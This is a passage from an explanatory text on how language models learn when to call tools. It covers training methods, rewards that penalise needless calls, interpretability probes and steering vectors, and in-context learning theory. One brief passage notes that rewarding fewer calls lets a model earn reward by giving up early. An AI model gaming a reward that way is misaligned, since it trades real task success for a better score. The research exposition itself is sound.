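In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made their training examples from written solutions to mathematics problems. An automatic procedure replaced hand calculations with short programs and their output, then discarded any solution with a faulty format or a wrong final answer. Training on the remaining solutions raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a competition for strong US school students, from 26.7 to 40.9 per cent.

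Training a model to match examples token by token suits teaching the format of a tool call, and Lambert describes instruction tuning in general as the stage that teaches formatting. But the model also learns to call a tool where the examples do, whether or not the call was needed. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, found two faults in public collections of examples. Some examples contained programs that could not run, followed by correct results that no interpreter had produced. Others came from weaker models, which had used tools for questions that a newer model could answer directly.

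The second fault arises because tool necessity, whether a model needs a tool to answer a question reliably, differs between models. In the prize-or-frog game, imitation failed because the expert had information that the student lacked. Here, the student can answer some questions without the tools that the expert used, but imitation teaches it to call them anyway. Yan and colleagues therefore ran all the code to check it, and removed questions that their own base model consistently answered without tools.

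### Reinforcement learning on results

ToRL and ReTool both rewarded only the final answer, 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and gave no reward for tool calls themselves. Both also excluded the interpreter's output from the loss, so the model learned to write programs but not to predict what they would print.

ToRL started from base models and used no example calls, although its prompt asked for reasoning combined with programs. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and training made the better ones more likely. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model trained similarly without an interpreter. That is a difference of only about four problems, because the contest has 30. ReTool's results are firmer, because Feng and colleagues averaged them over 32 runs. After training on the examples described above, their model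 reached 67.0 per cent with 400 steps of reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned only in text reached 40.0 per cent after 1,080 steps.

Training also changed how the models used code. Within 100 steps, the share of ToRL's answers that contained code rose from 40 to 80 per cent, and more of the code ran without errors. The model wrote fewer useless programs, such as those that came after its answer. In ReTool, code came earlier in the response and the programs grew to nearly five times their former length. The responses became 40 per cent shorter, because code replaced long calculations in words.

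Both models also began to correct themselves. In one case, ReTool's model ran a program that used a function called "greedy" without defining it. The interpreter returned an error, and the model wrote a new version that included the definition. ToRL's model repaired a program in the same way. On another problem, it reached an answer in words, checked it with a program, got a different result and revised its solution.

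| Behaviour | Toolformer | ToRL | ReTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a call in the right format | A few examples per tool | Requested in the prompt, no examples | Demonstrated |
| Choosing when to call | Selected by the loss test | Not demonstrated | Demonstrated, then moved earlier |
| Repairing code after an error | Ruled out by a limit of one call | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
| Writing less useless code | Not reported | Not demonstrated | Not reported |

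"Not demonstrated" here means absent from the tool-use training. The models had seen a lot of code in pretraining, presumably including error messages and corrections, and ToRL's model already used code in 40 per cent of its answers at the start. Reinforcement learning probably made existing habits more common rather than creating them from nothing. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, takes the same view of reinforcement learning in practice.

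### Why needless calls survive

Training on outcomes can increase tool use, reduce it or leave it alone. Hu and colleagues derive a simple equation for this, from an idealised version of the training. For a given question, let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts and D the accuracy of the rest. Then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

where t is training time. Tool use grows if attempts with tools succeed more often (C > D) and shrinks if they succeed less often (C < D). If the two are equally accurate, the reward exerts no pressure either way, so a harmless but needless habit persists.

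Hu and colleagues tested this with three sets of 2,000 examples. Each set included the same 500 solutions without tools. The other 1,500 solutions used one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set, then gave all three copies the same reinforcement learning.

| Calls per tool-using example | Answers that use a tool, after reinforcement learning | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy with tools switched off |
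|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The copy trained on the most tool calls made the fewest after reinforcement learning. Before that stage, it had scored 43.5 per cent with tools and 63.5 per cent without them, so the reward discouraged tool use. The first copy used a tool in three-quarters of its answers, with no measurable benefit. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the three copies.

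Hu and colleagues suspect that training on the long examples led to poor calls because those examples contained little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the one-call set. When they kept only the long examples with the most reasoning, accuracy improved on all five test sets.

In the opposite direction, outcome rewards can also produce too many calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, followed ReTool's procedure with a 7-billion-parameter model and saw calls per problem rise from 2.2 to 6.8. They state the condition for a worthwhile call as

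P(correct | tool) − P(correct | no tool) > extra cost of the call / value of a correct answer

Suppose the penalty for a call is a twentieth of the value of a correct answer, so the right-hand side is 0.05. If the calculator raises the chance of counting the screws correctly from 0.30 to 0.99, the model should use it. For 2 + 2, the gain is close to zero, so the model should answer directly. If the reward omits the penalty, the right-hand side is zero, and even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call.

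A model can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 mathematics problems. They gave every factual question an irrelevant label that looked like a reference to a web index. After training, they put the same label on school arithmetic problems. The share of problems on which the model searched the web rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent.

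A model that understood web search in the functional sense would search when it needed information, not just because it saw a label that often accompanied that need. Yang and colleagues found no comparable effect for labels that suggested programming, but their model had made little progress on the mathematics problems. In their experiments, a false cue affected the model's use of a tool only when the model had learned to use that tool well.

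### Rewarding a call only when it helps

The simplest way to reduce tool calls is to penalize each one during training. Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. Across three sets of mathematics problems, average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by about one point in the larger. But the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 40.0 to 35.8 per cent, so a fixed penalty may also discourage calls that hard problems need.

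Yan and colleagues explain why it is hard to choose the size of such a penalty. When a single score combines accuracy and efficiency, a quick wrong answer can score as well as a slow correct one. If the penalty is small enough to prevent this, differences in accuracy are so much larger that the penalty has little effect. They therefore score accuracy and efficiency separately, and compare efficiency only among correct answers to the same question.

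Suppose a model answers a question four times: correctly with no tool calls, correctly with two calls, and wrongly twice. Each correct answer scores +1 for accuracy and each wrong answer −1. The correct answer without calls also scores +1 for economy, the one with two calls scores −1, and the wrong answers score 0. Yan and colleagues give economy a weight of 0.15, so the totals are 1.15, 0.85, −1 and −1. Training therefore favours the correct answer without calls, but it still favours a correct answer with needless calls over any wrong one. If every attempt without a tool fails, the method does not discourage using the tool.

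Yan and colleagues' model, Metis, answers questions about images. Its rate of tool use fell from 98 per cent under accuracy-only training to as little as 2 per cent when training also rewarded fewer tool calls. Accuracy rose on all five comparison tests, for example from 88.7 to 91.1 per cent on a test of small details in large pictures. The low rate means that the questions seldom required a tool, so the results are better evidence that Metis avoids needless calls than that it makes necessary ones. When Yan and colleagues raised the weight of that reward to 0.20, accuracy fell on all five tests.

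Comparing a model's results with and without tools requires some attempts without them. If the model always calls a calculator during training, we cannot tell from the training data whether it would have been right without one. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore blocks tools in at least two of every 16 attempts. It also penalises extra calls less on questions that the model usually gets wrong, and *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts its penalty for difficulty in a similar way. Compared with ordinary outcome training, Chen and colleagues' method cut calls by 18 to 25 per cent and improved average performance by 7 to 10 per cent.

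In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the savings came from questions that required searching. The method barely reduced calls on school arithmetic, where they were most clearly needless because the model had answered 90.2 per cent of questions correctly before any of this training. It still made 1.01 calls per arithmetic question, compared with 1.08 under ordinary outcome training.

Rewarding good tool calls instead of penalizing bad ones can also cause problems. In *FaithEyes* (2026), the model received a bonus for helpful calls only if its final answer was correct. On questions too hard for the model, a sound call earned no more than a broken one, and tool use fell towards zero. Giving the bonus regardless of the final answer prevented this. But rewarding a model for making fewer calls is safe only when its answer is correct, because otherwise it can earn the reward by giving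 up early. When no tool suits the question, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives full reward if the model makes no call and no reward if it makes any.

Another approach is to judge each call directly. Yang and colleagues used a second language model to decide whether each call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 for each unnecessary one. The irrelevant label then no longer led to web searches on arithmetic problems. However, the test was whether "a competent model" would need the tool, which may differ from what the model in training needs. *AdaVDR* (2026), which trains a system to research questions about videos, bases its test on the model itself. It counts a call as necessary if the call finds useful information that the model cannot recover when the call is skipped. Giving necessary calls more weight in training raised their share of all calls from 54.6 to 76.2 per cent on one set of questions.

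Wu and colleagues measured how much a model could still gain by choosing better when to search the web. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to describe people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. It scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Taking the better result for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on 39 per cent of them. No model could match that figure, because it relies on seeing both results first, but it shows that searching improved some answers and damaged others, so the benefit depended on choosing the right questions to search. A model's need for help depends only on the model and the question, but the benefit of a search also depends on what it returns, and Wu and colleagues could not reliably predict that benefit in advance.

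## What happens inside a model when it decides whether to call a tool

In many current models, the decision to call a tool depends on whether the marker that opens a call gets the highest score at the start of the reply. Researchers can look for the activations that raise or lower this score, change them, and see whether the model still makes the call. They can also check whether those activations are related to the model's need for the tool, since that need differs from model to model.

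### Changing one verb

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the decision mainly in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their prompt described one file-writing tool and showed the format of a tool call. The user then asked the model to "save" the body of a function in a file called solve.py, and the model's first token opened a tool call. Changing only "save" to "explore" made the model start an ordinary text reply instead.

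Gong and colleagues built 500 such pairs from programming exercises, using five verbs that asked for execution (add, build, complete, save, write) and five that asked for analysis (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. They kept only pairs in which the verb switched the first token, so the pairs don't show how often a verb matters in ordinary requests. The pairs also vary what the user wants, not how well the model can do the task alone. The model cannot save a file without the tool, however good it is at programming, but it can discuss a function without one.

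### The vector at layer 24

Gong and colleagues used activation patching to find where the verb takes effect. They ran the model on an execution prompt and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the matching analysis prompt, replaced the activation at one layer and position with the stored one, and let the later layers continue from there. If the first token switched to a tool call, the stored activation carried the information from the execution prompt that triggers the call.

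Patching worked at the verb's position in the early layers, and in later layers at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its response. At layer 24, patching that position produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

Each patch used an activation from one particular prompt. To find what the prompts had in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the differences over the 300 pairs:

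v = (1/300) ∑ (hᵢ(execution) − hᵢ(analysis))

Here hᵢ is the activation for pair i at layer 24 and the last position, and v is the tool-call vector. Adding v on held-out analysis prompts raised the call marker's average score from 25.1 to 32.5, about its level on execution prompts, and raised the share of replies that opened a call from 0 to 100 per cent. Subtracting v on execution prompts lowered the score from 32.3 to 24.8 and stopped every call.

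A large enough disturbance might disrupt any network, so Gong and colleagues compared v with random vectors of the same length. They also tested v on other tools and on requests quite unlike the coding pairs.

| Setting | Text replies turned into calls by adding v | By a random vector | Calls stopped by removing v | By a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding pairs | 100% | 18.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
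| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Long customer-service tasks | 70.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| Requests with no verb of command, 1.5 times the strength | not tested | not tested | 100% | 16.2% |

For web search, database queries and email, the researchers kept the direction of v, which they had found on coding prompts, but rescaled its length for each tool. They used v unchanged for the customer-service tasks, which came from τ²-Bench, a test with simulated customers. At the points where they intervened in these tasks, the context contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and the model had 16 to 43 tools available. The model still made nearly two-thirds of the calls after v was removed, so something else in a long conversation must also contribute to a call.

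The results varied widely across the seven models tested, each with its own vector. On the customer-service tasks, adding the vector turned 92.0 per cent of text replies into calls in a Mistral model but only 7.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B. The random control was also less reassuring in Qwen3.5-9B. A random vector at 1.5 times the strength stopped 73.8 per cent of calls on the requests without a command verb, so much of the effect there was probably general disruption.

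### A tendency to call, and requests that suppress it

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt sets up a strong tendency to call a tool. "Explore" suppresses that tendency, while "save" largely leaves it unchanged rather than creating it.

They showed this by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the average probability of the call marker. The neutral requests used verbs such as "consider" and "handle".

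| Parts of the prompt before the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

When the prompt gave the call format but described no tool, the model still opened a call on almost every task. Adding a tool description made it more selective. Part of that effect came from the extra text itself, since unrelated text of the same length also made the model somewhat more selective. The tendency to call depends on there being a task, because the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

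Gong and colleagues then broke the outputs of layers 20 to 23 into features, small components that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on execution prompts. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models. When the researchers switched off the five features that suppressed calling most, the model opened a call on 25.5 per cent of unchanged analysis prompts. These features therefore restrain calls, but most of the restraint comes from elsewhere.

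A researcher labeled one group of features "non-necessity" to summarize the prompts that activate them most. These experiments varied the kind of request, so the label is weak evidence that the model had assessed its own abilities.

### Need measured by ten attempts

Testing whether models call tools when they need them requires measuring need separately for each model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every question ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a tool as unnecessary if all ten answers were correct, and as necessary otherwise. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called the tool.

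They used 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The "never calls" columns below show the mismatch a model would have had if it never called a tool, which equals the share of questions on which it needed one.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total mismatch | If it never called | Factual questions: total mismatch | If it never called |
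|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 14.4% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 40.6% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

The models' decisions about whether to call a tool did not match their need for it on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of factual questions. In seven of the eight cases, never calling the tool would have matched the model's need better. The errors also had no common direction, since Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too much but searched too little.

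The definition is strict, because a single failure in ten attempts is enough to class a problem as needing a tool. A model that solves a problem 98 per cent of the time still has about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten. Increasing the number of attempts from five to fifteen raised the average share of arithmetic problems classed as needing a tool from 26.2 to 34.7 per cent.

### Knowing and doing

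Cheng and colleagues next tested whether the mismatch arises because the model lacks information about whether it needs a tool or because it fails to use that information. They trained one probe to predict from the model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. On arithmetic, the need probe's predictions correlated with the truth at 0.4 or more across much of the network, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On factual questions, it reached that level in far fewer places. The call probe did well almost everywhere.

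Each linear probe defines a direction in the space of activations, along which its reading rises fastest. If the model based its calls on need, one would expect the need direction, w_n, and the call direction, w_c, to be similar. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w_n, w_c) = (w_n · w_c) / (|w_n| |w_c|)

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In some middle layers, the cosine between the directions for "a tool is needed" and "a call will follow" was fairly high, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. It fell close to zero in the late layers at the last position, where the model determines its first token. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the final-layer values were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. With a cosine this close to zero, moving an activation towards "a tool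 is needed" would hardly change the reading for "a call will follow".

Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model acted against the probe's prediction, often when the probe was very confident. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

The right angle between the need and call directions is less informative than it seems. In the arithmetic counts for Qwen3-8B, needing a tool and calling one correlate at only about 0.22, so probes trained on the two labels would probably point in rather different directions anyway. Whether the model knows anything is a separate question. Pushing activations along the call direction reversed 94.5 to 100 per cent of the mistaken decisions on arithmetic, which shows that the model uses that information. Cheng and colleagues did not test the need direction this way,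 and they describe their evidence about it as correlational.

### Why the probes' accuracies differ

Two other papers from May 2026 trained probes to detect whether a tool was needed, and reported quite different figures. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six Qwen and Llama models on tasks they designed to be easy, medium or hard. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used recorded agent runs and two other models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

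| Study | A tool counts as needed if | Questions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it | Arithmetic and TruthfulQA | 80–91% |
| Sun and colleagues | the model fails an attempt without it | Tasks at three set levels of difficulty | 85–89% |
| Tatsat and Shater | the next step in the record is a tool call | Steps in recorded agent tasks | 71–75% from sparse features, 81–82% from raw activations |

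Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 as their main result. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that 95 per cent of the probe's predictions are right. The three studies differ less in accuracy than in their main reported results.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the questions. Sun and colleagues' easy tasks include naming the capital of France, while their hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and facts about invented places, so the two groups are easy to separate. When the researchers applied the same probe to ordinary search questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

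Tatsat and Shater's labels instead record what the dataset's agent did next, which need not reflect what GPT-OSS or Gemma could do alone. Their figures are also lower partly because they first converted the activations into sparse features that a person can inspect, accepting a loss of six to ten points of accuracy. The features that best predicted a tool call responded to numbers, mathematical expressions and formal language. Removing the top ten changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in four of ten cases, but the researchers did not check whether the model's own calls changed.

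### A short steering sentence

A need probe can improve decisions, whatever it detects. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked calls according to their probe, mismatches in Qwen3-8B's arithmetic fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent. Never calling the calculator would have cut them to about 14 per cent, so the probe accounts for the smaller part of that gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the calculator far more often, the probe accounts for nearly all of the fall from 37.8 to 14.8 per cent.

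Sun and colleagues used a gentler method. If their probe predicted that the model could answer without a tool, the software began the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continued from that sentence and could still go against it. On average, tool calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the model in the prompt that tools were expensive prevented about as many calls but reduced accuracy by 8.4 points, because the model also dropped calls it needed.

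The sentence works because a model tends to stay consistent with the text already in its reply, just as it built on its own guess about the prize. Cheng and colleagues saw the same tendency when they asked models whether a tool was necessary. The models mostly acted on their answers, even though those answers were poor indicators of whether a tool was needed. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question.

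The Llama models did not always follow the steering sentence. With the probe's threshold at 0.5, accuracy fell from 79.5 to 69.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama it rose from 83.1 to 88.3 per cent, but it stayed near that level wherever Sun and colleagues set the threshold, so the probe's output can hardly explain the rise.

### Belief about one's limits, or a reading of the question

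A probe that predicts a model will fail on 867 × 671 may be detecting something like the model's belief that it is bad at long multiplication, or just that the question contains two three-digit numbers. Either could make the predictions accurate, but only the belief would count as "knowing".

As a partial check, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only on their easy and hard labels, which are the same for every model. At a similar number of calls, steering by this probe gave 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.8 per cent for the probe trained on the model's own failures. Steering by general difficulty therefore gave most of the benefit. The comparison was uneven because the difficulty probe had fewer training examples, and Sun and colleagues accept that the probe trained on the model's failures may also rely on surface cues.

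A sharper test is whether a model's activations predict its failures better than other models' failures do. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) made this comparison for factual recall without tools. A probe of the model's own activations predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, while the average failure rate of five other models on the same item reached 0.86 to 0.93. Most of what the probe detected was difficulty shared across the models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) probed reasoning models for difficulty and found that surface features of the problem explained about half the variation in the probe's output.

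In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a few requests for each tool, then used the averages to identify which tool a new request needed. But a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well. To separate the request from the decision, they reordered the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's choice without changing the request. In Gemma 3 4B, the final-layer reading matched the choice made under the current order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. In Qwen3-4B, it matched each choice 76 times. A reading can therefore follow the decision in one model and only the topic of the request in another. Interventions gave firmer evidence, as adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the call from one tool to the other in 56 to 78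 per cent of pairs.

Another possibility is that the model's output already reflects whether a tool is needed, but the threshold for calling one is wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found this pattern when models judged whether candidate answers were valid. The difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the candidates well, although the answers themselves were often wrong. A prompt that makes a model strongly inclined to call tools could have the same effect, and adjusting the threshold would then correct it. Sun and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, using the probability of the call marker in place of their probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 85.6 per cent, against 90.4 per cent with the probe. The wrong threshold is therefore not the whole explanation, at least in that model.

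Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest had 70 billion, and outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models. Results may not carry over smoothly between sizes. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of whether agents discover useful tools, small models tried the tools because they had to and large ones as a hedge, while mid-sized models often abandoned the tools and then failed without them. The behaviour of at least one larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does show a gap between recognising whether a tool is needed and acting on it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that this model and others with step-by-step reasoning often recognised that a task needed no tool but called one anyway.

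### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Probes can often predict whether a reasoning model will call a tool before it starts writing out its reasoning, which is where it would seem to weigh whether it needs one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to make this prediction. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token, and these early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

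This alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect, since the answer to an obvious question is predictable however carefully one thinks about it. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the activations towards or away from a tool call. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Depending on the model and the test, steering reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. Steering with an unrelated vector reversed none. However, the steering continued while the model was writing, so the experiment does not show that the model's state before the reasoning had already determined the decision.

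### Whether need enters the decision

If a model based its tool calls on need, it would have an internal state that tracked its chance of failing without the tool, and changing that state would change whether it made the call. Such a model would also understand its own limits in the functional sense. The tool-call vector does change the decision, but the influences that Gong and colleagues traced to it are the format of the prompt and the kind of request. The need probes detect a signal that correlates with failure, but no experiment has yet shown that this signal affects tool calls.

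Models call tools more often when they need them. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic counts, Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 76 per cent of the problems for which it needed one and on 45 per cent of the others. Llama-3.1-8B used it on 26 and 14 per cent. This pattern could come from some assessment of need or from a habit of calling the calculator when an expression looks long. The habit is the simpler explanation, and it is consistent with the behaviour of the model that learned to search the web whenever it saw an irrelevant label.

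Pushing activations along the need direction and counting the calls would help decide between them, since the claim at issue is about calls. Cheng and colleagues considered such a test meaningless because no output faithfully shows what a model believes about its need, but counting calls doesn't require such an output. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* reports the equivalent test for difficulty on a Qwen model. The push changed the probe's reading in later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning.

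## How models adapt to context, and which abilities count as emergent

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, but a new context can make the same model translate, classify film reviews or call a calculator. In one case, changing a single word from "save" to "explore" stopped Qwen3-8B from calling a tool.

In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and GPT-3 was not explicitly pretrained to learn from examples.

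### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues suppose that each document in the training data follows a hidden concept, θ, such as the usual order of a biography: name, nationality, occupation. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to infer the concept from the sentences so far. It can do the same with a list of examples. In a simplified form, with x for a name and y for the word that follows, the calculation is

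P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

P(y | x, examples) = ∑ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | examples), summing over θ

Suppose the task is either to give a person's nationality or to give their occupation, and the model initially gives the nationality task a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that the correct nationality has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task, since a sentence about someone's work may also open with a nationality. Each example that gives the correct nationality then multiplies the odds of the nationality task by 0.6/0.1, or 6.

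| Examples seen | Odds of nationality against occupation | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The examples improve the model's performance without changing its parameters, by shifting its prediction towards one of two tasks it could already do. Conditioning on the examples is correct because they come from outside the model, so there is no risk of self-delusion.

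Real prompts don't quite fit the theory, because in a biography the word "German" is seldom followed by another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's error still falls to the lowest possible level as examples accumulate, as long as each example reveals more about the task than these odd transitions obscure. The proof assumes a perfect predictor and artificial documents generated by a simple random process. They also trained small networks on such documents. The networks learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial to this.

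Large language models only approximate this calculation. Because it uses multiplication, the order of the examples should not matter, but it affects real models' answers. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes another test. A Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example, and language models' predictions did not meet this condition. The theory is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why predicting coherent documents teaches a model to infer tasks than as an exact account of the computation.

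### Recognising a task or learning one

A model that picks between nationality and occupation is recognising a task it already knows. To learn a task, it would have to pick up a rule that only the context supplies. Researchers separate these two abilities by changing the examples' answers, called labels.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, normally with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones from the same set of possible answers lowered scores by at most about 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from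 the text. The examples helped mainly by showing the models what kind of text and which possible answers to expect.

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so they cannot show whether a model would follow a new one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore reversed the labels in the examples, marking positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should do worse than chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. It would have fallen to about 10 per cent if the model had reversed every answer. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and small models in other families barely changed their answers.

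The Bayesian calculation can reconcile the two experiments. Suppose each label has a probability of 0.9 under the task it fits and 0.1 under the opposite one. Random labels fit the ordinary and reversed tasks equally often, so their effects cancel and the model falls back on the ordinary task. Each reversed label multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 9, so seven examples would make it the more likely task even if its odds started at one in a million. Lu and colleagues gave 16 examples of each class, so the small models that ignored them either were not updating this way or could not represent the reversed task.

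Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint about the task. Large models lost little accuracy, but small ones lost much more. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and did clearly better only with 540 billion. Large models can therefore learn at least simple rules from context, as well as recognise familiar ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed in other base and chat models that larger models follow reversed labels more readily.

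Post-training can weaken this ability. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than the base model did, but their accuracy on reversed labels never fell below chance, whereas the base model's fell to 31 per cent. Instruction tuning had strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of words more than their ability to override them. Training on arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability, even though that training included no reversed labels, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023).

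### Induction heads and function vectors

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the word that followed "cat" before, and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Induction heads also work on random tokens, so researchers can find them by repeating a random sequence and recording where each head attends. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified model, the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context's length.

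The word "Polish" does not appear in the prompt about Marie Curie, so the model cannot produce it by literal copying. It needs some internal representation of the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for one by giving models examples of simple tasks, such as finding a word's opposite, and averaging each attention head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which obscured the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

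Todd and colleagues chose the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effect and added their average outputs together to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations at an early-middle layer made the model do the task even when the prompt contained a single word and no examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

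| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed prompts of the form "When I think of the word X, it usually means", adding the vector for opposites raised the share of replies that contained the opposite from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow and does not contain the answer itself. Like the vector for opposites, the tool-call vector triggered a behaviour in prompts quite unlike those it came from.

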